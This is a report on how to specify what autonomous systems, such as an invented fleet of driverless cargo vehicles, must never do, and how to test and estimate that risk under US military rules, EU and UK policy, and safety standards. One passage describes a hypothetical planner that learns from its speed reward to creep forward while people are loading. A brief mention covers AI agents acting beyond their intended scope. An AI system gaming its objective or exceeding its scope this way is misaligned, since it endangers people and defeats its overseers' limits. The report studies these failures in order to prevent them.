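# Specifying what an autonomous system must not do, and estimating the risk before fielding

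## What it means to say what a system must not do

An autonomous system chooses its own actions in response to its surroundings, without a person directing each one. Driverless cars are a familiar example. Others are the autonomous uncrewed vehicles that armed forces are developing for land, sea and air, and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer network. Fielding a system means putting it into real use after development. Fielding follows test and evaluation, in which people run the system to collect evidence about its behaviour and use that evidence to judge whether it is fit for use.

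Much of test and evaluation concerns whether a system can do its job. A harder part concerns what else it might do. A system's prohibited behaviours are the actions or states it must never produce, or must produce less often than a stated rate. Someone has to decide what these are, and testers then have to find out how likely each one is and how much harm it would cause. The methods come from military testing, system safety engineering (the discipline of identifying how a machine could hurt people so that the harm can be prevented), automated driving and, more recently, the testing of AI agents.

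### An invented fleet

A hypothetical fleet of 20 uncrewed cargo vehicles shares the roads and yards of a military base with people on foot. Each vehicle makes 10 stops a day on 250 days a year, so the fleet makes 50,000 stops a year. The fleet's operating domain, the conditions it is designed to work in, includes darkness, rain and crowded loading yards. Its requirement is to deliver the load, and its prohibition is that a vehicle must not move while a person is loading or unloading it.

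Testers need different evidence for the requirement to deliver loads than for the prohibition on moving while someone is reaching into the cargo bed. They can learn very little about the prohibition from a good delivery record, because a vehicle that delivers every load on time may have rolled forward at a dozen stops while someone was reaching in. Nor does obeying the prohibition show that a vehicle can deliver, since one that never leaves its parking space also obeys it. Testers can check a delivery at a definite place and moment, whereas the prohibition applies during every second of every stop.

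Safety engineers also distinguish a harmful act from the condition that makes it possible. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm when the surroundings are unfavourable. A cargo vehicle standing on a slope with a weak brake is a hazard. It harms nobody in an empty yard, but it may kill a person standing between the tailgate and a wall.

### Why meeting every requirement is not enough

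Even if the invented cargo fleet passes every test in its contract, the prohibited behaviour remains possible, partly because engineers write requirements for the situations they foresee. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the details of the scenarios that an autonomous system may meet are fundamentally unknown when people write its requirements. The fleet's contract might cover loading at a dock and at a warehouse door, but it would probably leave out a mechanic lifting a toolbox off a vehicle that has stopped with a flat tyre, even though the mechanic is also unloading the vehicle.

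Writing the prohibition into the requirements helps, but it is harder than it looks. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that has to avoid objects in its workspace while it grasps a tool. "The arm shall not contact objects" contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool", because the tool is an object. Limiting the ban to objects on a reference list can remove the contradiction, but no list can include everything that might enter the workspace, and the arm could hit an unlisted object without violating the requirement.

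With most machines, a trained person has filled such gaps. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, observe that testers have traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety assurance, both on the test range and in the field. A truck driver, for example, needs no written instruction to wait while a colleague leans into the cargo bed. The Department of Defense notes that the concept of operations, the document that sets out who will use the system, where, for what and how, also leaves many assumptions unstated because human readers can infer them. When no person operates the system, somebody has to make each of those assumptions explicit, and much of the responsibility for safety passes from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Human operators do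 not guarantee safety either, since by the Department's own account accidents with its systems kill several people every year even though the operators are highly trained.

Autonomy adds a difficulty because the system chooses among actions nobody wrote down. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, describe machines that build a model of their surroundings, extrapolate possible courses of action from it instead of choosing from a predefined list, then rank them and select one. They judge that testers could never try even a representative sample of the combinations of sensor inputs, memory contents, missions and available actions, because there are too many.

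Testing is harder when the system has learned its behaviour from data. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It also notes that developers change the configuration of these systems quickly. Both facts make it risky to generalise from a particular test.

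Some machines with a degree of autonomy are easier to test than this. Sparrow and colleagues exempt anti-lock brakes, which act when the reading from one well-understood sensor crosses a fairly simple threshold. A cargo vehicle that has to tell a person loading it from a person walking past is much harder to test.

### Four sources of unwanted behaviour

If one of the invented vehicles rolls backwards while a soldier is lifting a crate off it, an investigator might trace the movement to any of four sources, each of which would need a different repair.

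A component may have broken. For example, the parking brake may leak pressure, so that the vehicle rolls down a slope even though its software has commanded it to stay. A software bug also counts as this kind of failure, because the program does not meet its specification.

An accident can also happen when every component works as specified but the design does not suit the situation. For example, the vehicle's person detector may be specified to recognise only standing adults, and the soldier is crouching behind the tailgate. It can be hard to tell whether a broken part or an unsuitable design caused a real accident. Sparrow and colleagues discuss two crashes in which a Tesla in a semi-autonomous mode hit a stationary fire engine at 60 miles an hour, and a collision at night in which an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian. Writing in 2018, before federal investigators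 had finished their work, they could not say whether hardware failures, software defects or deliberate design choices were to blame.

Emergent behaviour arises from interactions among parts, systems or people, and nobody explicitly programmed it. Suppose each cargo vehicle backs up a metre whenever another vehicle needs room to pass. Tests with a single vehicle never trigger this rule, but in a crowded yard, a vehicle arriving at the dock makes its neighbour back into the person loading it. Parts of a single machine can also interfere with each other. The Department of Defense gives the example of an acoustic communications array that interferes with a sonar sensor, and warns of integrated systems that fail even though their components are "fully functioning".

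Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) note in *Trustworthy Autonomy* that emergent behaviour can be expected or unexpected, and desirable or undesirable. Vehicles working well as a team show expected, desirable behaviour, and testers should confirm that it functions correctly. They should also minimise the probability of unexpected, undesirable behaviour. For that they need both live and simulated environments where several autonomous agents and people act together, because testing one vehicle alone cannot show how vehicles interact.

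The remaining source is a goal that the system pursues by forbidden means. Suppose the designers of the invented fleet train its planning software to shorten delivery times. In training, vehicles that creep forward during loading save a few seconds per stop because people hurry and step back, so the training reinforces creeping. No component has failed, the detector has registered the person, and no other vehicle is involved. The vehicle breaches the prohibition because doing so shortens delivery times. Practitioners voice a similar worry about AI agents that work through software. TechTarget, a trade publication, reports advice that tests should allow for an agent acting beyond its intended scope, but this advice doesn't indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

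The four categories overlap. A reward for speed is a design choice, so the creeping vehicle could also count as unsuitable design. Keeping it separate is useful because the two problems need different fixes. A better detector would protect the crouching soldier, but it would not stop a vehicle that moves even when the person is in plain view.

Malfeasance, as used here, covers any of these breaches. It means a prohibited act that the system itself commits, whether or not anyone can ascribe intent to it. In everyday English the word suggests an official who knowingly does wrong, but here the leaking brake counts as much as the creeping vehicle. Testers do not use it as a fixed term. It does not occur in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and the glossary of the 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems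 has no entry for it. The manual's nearest equivalent is a measure of how often the system "performed unintended tasks". That measure is broader because it would also include harmless acts that nobody prohibited, such as an unplanned detour.

### Developmental and operational testing

Some of these sources are more likely to show up early in testing and others late. In the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), developmental testing continues throughout a system's acquisition, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). It helps engineers with the design and verifies that the product meets its technical specifications and contract. Operational testing focuses on tactics and operating concepts, which in practice means testing whether the system works for its users in the way they will use it.

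For the invented fleet, developmental testers might place a dummy at the tailgate in a closed yard and try a range of positions, slopes and light levels. Operational testers would have ordinary soldiers load real cargo in the rain with other vehicles nearby. Either kind of test could reveal a leaking brake, but the crouching soldier and the crowded yard are more likely to turn up in operational testing, because people at work do things that no engineer planned for. A dummy is still useful because the test itself can hurt somebody. Haugh and colleagues expect an autonomous system's software to contain major bugs throughout developmental testing and into operational testing.

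### Proving presence and proving absence

If developmental testers see a vehicle move once with the dummy at the tailgate, they know that version of the vehicle can do it, however many times it stays still afterwards. If they watch 1,000 stops and the vehicle never moves, they know only that it stayed still at those stops. It might still move at a later stop where the slope is steeper, the camera lens is wetter or the soldier is shorter.

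"The vehicle never moves during loading" is a general statement, so it is true only if the vehicle stays still at every stop, including those that have yet to happen. A single movement during loading refutes it and proves that the vehicle sometimes moves during loading. A finite number of stops without movement cannot prove the general statement unless they cover every possibility, and for a system of this kind they never do.

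The Department of Defense states the point more mildly: "Proving that something exists is far easier than proving that something does not exist." Proving a system safe is the harder task because it means proving that hazards do not exist. The Department adds that the challenge grows when designers remove the human operator, who was an independent layer of protection. A driver might catch a fault that the testers missed, but the cargo fleet has no drivers, so safety depends more on the evidence gathered before fielding.

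Within limits, developers can prove, rather than test, that a system will not do something. Haugh and colleagues describe formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying a property of software and verifying that the software has it. One of their examples, that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is still rotating, has the same form as the prohibition on the cargo vehicles. The techniques work only on systems up to a certain size and cannot assure every desired property, and any later change to the system risks invalidating the proof.

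A proof about software holds only for what the software receives and commands. Developers might correctly prove that the vehicle's computer never orders a movement while the detector reports a person, but the proof would not cover the leaking brake or the soldier whom the detector does not recognise.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit research organisation for which Haugh, Sparrow and Porter all wrote, concludes that the normal sequence of tests cannot cover every decision context an autonomous system could face, and that developers and commanders need another kind of assurance. Sparrow and colleagues cite a precedent in military systems that contain energetic materials, such as explosives. The armed forces field these systems after analyses have put the probability of a catastrophic failure at typically less than one in a million or one in ten million, which is far too low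 for tests to demonstrate. The case for fielding then rests on all the available evidence, including test results.

### Risk

Testing cannot show that the probability of a prohibited behaviour is zero, so testers have to estimate that probability and the consequences of the behaviour. Risk combines the two. Severity is how bad the resulting harm would be, and exposure is the number of occasions on which the behaviour could occur, such as stops, hours or tasks.

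The invented fleet's exposure is 50,000 stops a year. A fault that makes a vehicle move during loading at one stop in 10,000 would probably stay hidden through a test of 1,000 stops, then appear about five times a year in service. Whether the base can accept that rate depends on the severity of the harm, since equally probable faults can pose very different risks. A creep of two centimetres on open ground may only startle a soldier, while a metre in reverse towards a dock wall may kill one.

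Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time. It would therefore also be a mistake to treat the 20 vehicles as 20 separate drivers. A faulty software update would reach every loading yard on the base, whereas a careless driver endangers only the people around one truck.

One safeguard that lowers the risk is a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that watches the system in use and stops or overrides it when it is about to break a limit. On a cargo vehicle, the monitor might cut power to the wheels whenever the tailgate is open, but this would not keep a vehicle with a leaking brake from rolling down a slope. The risk that remains after all the safeguards is the residual risk, and a named person must accept it before fielding.

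## What the rules require before fielding

The person who accepts the residual risk of a US military system relies on tests that others planned under written rules. Two Department of Defense documents bear most directly on the search for unwanted behaviour. Directive 3000.09 sets policy for autonomous weapons, and Manual 5000.101 sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, armed or not. Each program must draw up its own list of acts that its system must never commit, since neither document contains one. The two documents also require the program, within limits, to look for behaviour that its list leaves out.

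### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is a reissue of Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Its guidelines are meant to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements (roughly, the use of force against the wrong people or things). The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organisation, quoted almost the same words from the 2012 directive.

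The glossary defines "failure" broadly, as an actual or perceived loss of intended function or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". Possible causes include coding errors, human error, jamming, enemy deception and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A weapon that does not do what people intended has therefore failed, even if every component met its specification.

Under the same definition, to "minimise" unintended engagements means to reduce them to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job. The Department rules out meeting this requirement with a weapon that never engages anything. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, so a planner who wants one has to find it elsewhere or propose it. The directive does make the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

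Section 3 of the directive requires weapons to go through realistic developmental and operational testing, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a search for behaviour that nobody listed. The requirement applies whatever acquisition route the weapon takes, but it specifies no method and no minimum amount of searching.

A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. This requirement is easier to test, since testers can have a target drive out of the permitted area and watch whether the weapon follows it.

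When the software changes after the initial operational tests, testers have to check that the changes have not degraded critical safety features and identify any new operating states, the directive's term for values that describe the system's status. Suppose somebody armed the invented cargo fleet and then sent it an update that added a mode in which a vehicle backs up to let another pass. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Department's senior official for operational testing, could require extra tests of that mode, and might require a new test of the whole vehicle if the update altered how the vehicle switches between modes.

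### Who approves an autonomous weapon

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

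Before development, the officials examine the design and the test plans. Among other things, they check that the design and the weapon's intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they examine the test results. The tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's likely countermeasures, and the rigour of the assessment should match the consequences of an unintended engagement. The officials also verify that a monitoring regime is in place, and that programmers can change the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that testing missed and that comes to light during operations.

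An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the officials reviewed.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles by engaging materiel (equipment, not people). Autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel are also exempt. All of these weapons must still be tested under section 3. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. On the directive's wording, the waiver does not remove the section 3 testing requirement either, but the three officials would not check that the testing had been done.

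Little about the review is on the public record, so it is hard to say how well it works. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Lawfare also describes a widespread misperception, both inside and outside the Department, that the directive bans certain kinds of weapon. The directive sets conditions for approving a weapon and contains no list of forbidden ones.

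### The dispute over "unintended engagement"

The 2023 reissue changed the definition of an unintended engagement, the event the directive exists to prevent. Under the 2012 text, force counted as an unintended engagement if it damaged people or things that the weapon's operators had not meant to attack. The 2023 text replaced the words "resulting in damage to" with "against" and "human operators" with "commanders or operators". Both versions include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

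Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected to the change in its review of the new directive. The new wording does allow a narrower reading. Suppose a missile hits the tank its operator meant to hit, and the blast kills a bystander. Under the 2012 wording, the death looks like an unintended engagement, because the force resulted in damage to a person whom nobody had chosen as a target. Under the 2023 wording, a lawyer could argue that the operator used force only against the tank, so the death would be an unintended engagement only if it went beyond acceptable collateral damage.

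In another respect the new wording is broader, because it doesn't require damage. A weapon that fires at a friendly truck and misses has still used force against an object that nobody meant to attack, which is an unintended engagement under the 2023 text but arguably was not one under the 2012 text. Dropping the word "human" probably matters little, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. Adding commanders may matter more, because the definition doesn't settle whose intention counts if a commander approved an area full of targets but the operator expected the weapon to attack only one.

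The Department of Defense published its reasons for the reissue before Human Rights Watch's review, and they include no answer to the objection. It attributed the update to changes within the Department, changes in the world and its own requirement to reissue directives periodically. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported that the core of the policy remained unchanged. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense, a defence news site, similarly said that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits.

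None of this specifies how a tester should classify the bystander or the near miss. A team that counts every shot at the wrong object, whether or not it hits, will gather more data on a rare event than a team that counts only damage. A program should therefore write its definition into the test plan before the first trial.

### The testing manual

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), took effect in December 2024. Unlike the directive on weapons, it also applies to unarmed systems, so in principle it covers the invented cargo fleet.

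The manual lists what testing of an AI model on its own "may include", but it requires testing of the complete system to include, among other things, an evaluation of the consequences of potential errors, deficiencies and vulnerabilities. If the person detector in the invented fleet missed one crouching soldier in 500 photographs, testers would also have to find out what the vehicle does after a miss, such as whether it drives off or a sensor on the tailgate holds it in place.

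Testers must also characterise emergent behaviour. The manual pairs this requirement with negative testing, in which testers deliberately give a system invalid or unexpected inputs. It defines emergent behaviour more narrowly than this report does, as unexpected behaviour that arises from the interaction of simple components "within a complex AI system". When one of the invented cargo vehicles makes its neighbour back into a loader, the movement clearly fits that definition only if the testers treat the fleet as one system. Testers must also find a behaviour before they can characterise it, and the manual gives less guidance on how to do that. It names techniques such as fuzz testing, which feeds software random and unexpected inputs, but does not require any particular one.

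The record-keeping requirements are clearer. The test team must document unexpected or emergent behaviour and record the problems it discovers, so that they can inform later tests. The test organisations must also document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment. If a cargo vehicle, for example, creeps two centimetres during loading but delivers its crate on time, the creep still belongs in the record. Such notes take little effort and may record the first sign of a fault that later moves a vehicle by a metre.

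Test plans must account for conditions that could push a system outside its "expected parameters and quantified bounds". The manual's examples are hallucinations and data poisoning, where somebody corrupts the data used to train or test a model. The clause is oddly worded, because testers must meet this duty by choosing test cases "within" the system's performance envelope. On a strict reading, they could comply by testing the invented fleet in the heaviest rain the contract allows, without ever testing it in a flooded yard.

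Other passages support a more generous reading. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. It must include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. The test strategy must include simulations of rare and dangerous conditions, and testers must use both live and simulated trials to explore failure states safely. They must also judge how well users can predict a system's actions once it has left its expected envelope, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. The invented fleet has no drivers, so the user might be a soldier reaching into the cargo bed, who would be badly placed to react.

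These duties do not set a minimum number of trials or a maximum rate of breaches. The manual bases the scope of testing on a risk assessment, and turning that assessment into a test plan is a separate task.

### Where the duties stop

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding it for good results, and generative AI produces text, images or other content. The Department plans to extend the manual to these techniques when test procedures for them mature.

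The manual covers only part of the software in a hypothetical cargo vehicle. It covers the person detector, which learned from labelled photographs, but excludes the planning software that caused the creeping during loading, because that software learned by reinforcement.

The exclusion names techniques rather than systems, so its scope is open to argument. A contractor could claim that the Department has no procedure for the planning software and therefore no right to demand tests of it. A tester could reply, more convincingly, that the manual requires an evaluation of the whole vehicle, and that nobody can evaluate how a vehicle behaves while ignoring the software that controls when it moves. The text is also somewhat inconsistent, since it excludes generative AI but lists hallucination, a fault of generated content, among the conditions that test plans must consider.

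The directive has a wider gap because it excludes unarmed platforms, autonomous or not, along with cyberspace capabilities and anything else that is not a weapon system. The invented fleet falls outside it. The directive therefore does not require an Under Secretary to approve the vehicles, or anyone to analyse them for unanticipated emergent behaviour. Both requirements would apply if the base added a gun that chose its own targets. The directive's scope depends on whether a system applies force as a weapon, although an unarmed vehicle can also kill.

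The directive also excludes software agents that attack computer networks, even if an adversary would regard them as weapons. For the cargo vehicles, the planner can still use the manual and the military's general system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which includes tables of severity and probability.

### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, required the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the Secretary of Defense, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. It does not specify which definitions or approvals should change. The new text must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster while requiring systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

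The update had not appeared by 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated but not rewritten from scratch. It is unclear whether the Department met the September deadline or what a new edition would change. The 2023 text is the latest whose contents are established, so a planner should check for a newer edition before building a test program on its definitions.

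The memorandum does not name Manual 5000.101, but it orders the Secretary to bring all relevant policies and guidance into line with the new guidance once it exists, and then to review them annually. That order would cover the manual. No reissue of the manual has been confirmed, so its exclusion of reinforcement learning and generative AI presumably still applies.

A separate order, which may matter more to testers, required the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security within 120 days, or by 3 October 2026. White House officials review the methods, which are then published only "where appropriate", so some may stay classified. The memorandum also defines robustness to include performance "outside intended operating conditions". If the new methods use that definition, they will settle the question of the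 flooded yard, which the manual leaves open.

The White House wants contracts to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The maker of the hypothetical cargo vehicles may therefore be unable to keep its own remote switch for halting the fleet after discovering a fault. The base would need its own switch, and testers would need to try it.

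Some proposals for the new directive would extend the duty to search for emergent behaviour. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. If the Department agreed, testers would probably have to look for emergent behaviour in targeting software even when it isn't attached to a missile.

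A recent change in US military doctrine makes this more pressing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report from Bloomberg News, describes an April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine that foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, humans initiate them at present. A Pentagon official responded that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine's new chapter concerns the future. But a person who only monitors can't prevent a wrong action by declining to start it, and has to notice it and stop it in time. Tests of such systems would have to measure how quickly people notice wrong actions.

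### Duties outside the US military

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is more explicit than either US document about the duty to look for risks. Providers of high-risk AI systems must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using a system as intended. They must also evaluate risks that may emerge under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Examples would be a soldier climbing into a cargo bed to eat lunch, or two vehicles from different makers meeting in a narrow yard. The Act also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, so they can't wait until after the trials to decide what failure rate is tolerable.

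The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so even a European army could run the invented fleet on its bases without meeting these duties. If the maker also sold the vehicle to civilian ports, the exclusion would not cover those sales. If the vehicle counted as high-risk there, the army might benefit from the tests required for the civilian sales. The word "foreseeable" also limits a provider's duty. The provider must think hard about what people might do, but need not discover what nobody could have predicted.

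UK defence policy addresses some of what the European exclusion leaves open. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across defence, not only to weapons, so it would cover an unarmed cargo vehicle. It builds on the Ministry's ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and the mitigation of bias and harm. Under JSP 936, the Ministry expects teams to assess risks and gather assurance evidence throughout a system's life. Because it is internal policy, the Ministry can revise it without Parliament's approval.

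ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, goes into more detail about method. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a detector misses a crouching soldier or a driver misuses a feature in a foreseeable way. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must then reduce the risk from the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Of the rules discussed here, this standard gives the clearest instruction to search for hazards that nobody has listed.

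UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a US standard for evaluating autonomous products. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls for developers to consider, and they have to justify leaving any out. An independent assessor must examine the argument. The standard does not prescribe a fixed set of road tests or a passing score.

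Neither standard binds a military base unless a contract or regulation requires it. The base buying the hypothetical cargo fleet could put both into its contract. The maker would then have to argue, with evidence, that it had searched for loading scenarios missing from its specification. Directive 3000.09 would not impose that duty on an unarmed vehicle.

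## Drawing up the list of prohibited behaviours

A team of designers, testers, safety engineers, lawyers and the people who do the job by hand today is well suited to listing what a program must not do, because each group knows about different dangers.

### Where the entries come from

Some entries come from the law. For an armed system, the team would list the acts forbidden by the law of war and the rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when troops may use force), such as firing at someone who is surrendering. The invented cargo fleet carries no weapons, so its lawyers would look at workplace safety law and the base's traffic rules. The team can also draw on safety standards, especially UL 4600, which has long lists of hazards.

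The team would read the base's reports of truck and forklift injuries to learn what has already gone wrong. Such reports tend to leave out near misses, and they can't include accidents that only a driverless vehicle would have.

Operators' habits are harder to collect because experienced people rarely think of them as rules. Suppose the truck drivers at the invented fleet's base never pull away until the loader has slapped the side panel twice. The slap isn't in any manual, and a driver might not mention it in an interview, so someone on the team has to ride along, notice it and ask what it is for. The team would then add the rule that a cargo vehicle must not drive off until the loader has signalled.

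The team also has to consider people who never chose to deal with the vehicles, such as joggers, cleaners and visiting families, and people who might misuse them. A soldier could ride on the tailgate to save a walk, or tape over a sensor that keeps stopping the vehicle. Watching a loading yard for a few days would probably reveal misuse that nobody had suggested in a meeting.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

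People who work with a system may know a danger well and still leave it out of the design. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an automated test vehicle that Uber had built from a Volvo SUV struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Sparrow and colleagues had left the cause of the crash open, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator, later reported that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). The NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have contributed, and the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure.

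The software predicted an object's path from its recent movements and from a goal assigned according to its type. For instance, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane, but it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross if it tracked the person steadily and kept the classification "pedestrian", but it never classified this woman as a pedestrian. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it switched several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each switch it stopped using her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the automated vehicle's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

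The NTSB attributed the wrong predictions to the software's failure to account for people crossing away from crosswalks, together with the misclassification and the discarded tracking history. An entry about such crossings would have exposed only the first weakness. A broader entry, such as "must not hit a person on the road, whatever the software takes the person for", would have covered all three.

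Uber knew enough to write either entry. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing midblock, and Uber's training prepared them for jaywalkers. Accident records would have been less useful, because ten years of crash history for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries. In a one-day count after the crash, the city recorded 66 pedestrians along about 500 feet of the road, which had no sidewalk, though a nearby event probably inflated the number. Even so, Uber might have learned more from a day of counting pedestrians than from the crash history.

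The gap in the design was one of several causes. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and they criticised Uber for rarely checking what its operators did. They also thought drugs might have impaired the pedestrian's perception and judgement. Uber later changed the software so that it could predict a crossing outside a crosswalk and keep an object's history when its classification changed.

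### Deriving entries from the design

A team can't draw up the list from experience alone if nobody has operated the system yet. It can also derive prohibited behaviours from the system's design, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. Analysts treat accidents as failures of control. The analysis covers correct commands that a vehicle carries out badly, as well as wrong commands that it carries out perfectly. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems includes STPA among its test-planning methods.

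The analysis starts with losses, meaning harm to anything that the people with a stake in the system value, as Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook*. For the invented cargo fleet, the losses might be death or injury, damaged cargo, damaged vehicles or buildings, and undelivered loads. The team then names the hazards, which are states of the whole vehicle that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. It might settle on four:

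- H1: the vehicle moves while a person is loading or unloading it.
- H2: the vehicle comes too close to a person or an object while it is moving.
- H3: the vehicle stands where it keeps people from escaping danger or getting help.
- H4: the vehicle travels with an unsecured load.

In STPA, a weak brake is one possible cause of H1, so it is not in this list, although engineers who use other methods would call it a hazard. Leveson and Thomas leave causes out at this stage because a team that fixes on one cause early can easily overlook the others. They recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, and they advise against the word "unsafe", since "the vehicle moves unsafely" does not specify which movements are unsafe. A hazard also cannot be a state that the vehicle needs to do its job, so "the vehicle is moving" does not qualify, even though it could lead to an injury.

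Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. In the invented fleet, a dispatcher sends orders to the fleet software, which gives each vehicle's planning software a destination. The planning software commands the motor and the brake. A person detector, a tailgate switch and wheel sensors send information back. An arrow means only that the designers have provided a route for a command, so analysts do not assume that the command will arrive or be obeyed.

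Sometimes a flaw is visible from the diagram alone. In the one just described, no arrow leads from the soldier loading the vehicle to the planning software, so the soldier cannot tell the software that loading isn't finished.

### Four ways to get "drive off" wrong

The team then considers four ways each command could create a hazard. The controller may fail to give the command, or may give it when that is dangerous. It may give an otherwise safe command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it may let the command last too long or end it too soon.

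Suppose the invented vehicle's planning software has a "drive off" command that releases the brake and powers the wheels for as long as the command lasts. A first pass might produce these entries:

| Fault in the command | Entry for the invented vehicle | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not command "drive off" while the vehicle is blocking an ambulance | H3 |
| Given | The planner commands "drive off" while a person is loading or unloading | H1 |
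| Given | The planner commands "drive off" in reverse while a person stands between the tailgate and a wall | H2 |
| Given | The planner commands "drive off" at full acceleration while the cargo is unstrapped | H4 |
| Wrong time or order | The planner commands "drive off" too early, as the loader returns with another crate | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The planner commands "drive off" before the warning tone has sounded | H2 |
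| Wrong time or order | The planner commands "drive off" too late, after people have given up waiting and begun to walk in front | H2 |
| Wrong duration | The planner keeps "drive off" in force after a person walking alongside has reached into the cargo bed | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The planner ends "drive off" too soon, so that the vehicle stops across the yard's only exit | H3 |

One of the nine entries comes from the prohibition that the fleet started with. The entries about reversing and full acceleration come from a further check, because a command that includes a direction or an amount can have the wrong one. The last two entries depend on how the designers built the command. If they had used separate "start" and "stop" commands, neither would have a duration, and the team would record the same dangers as a "stop" command given too late or too early.

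A vehicle that never moved would satisfy every entry in the table except the one about the ambulance, and a list of only prohibited acts would omit that entry. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) describes a result from theoretical computer science that explains why both kinds of entry are necessary: any claim that a system is dependable breaks down into claims about what will not happen and claims about what must eventually happen.

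Each entry names the controller, the type of fault, the command, the context and the hazard that could follow. The context needs the most care because, according to Leveson and Thomas, it should describe the actual situation, regardless of what the controller registers. If the team wrote "while the detector reports a person" instead of "while a person is loading or unloading", the entry would no longer cover the undetected soldier crouching behind the hypothetical vehicle's tailgate. In Tempe, an entry about objects classified as pedestrians would have had the same defect.

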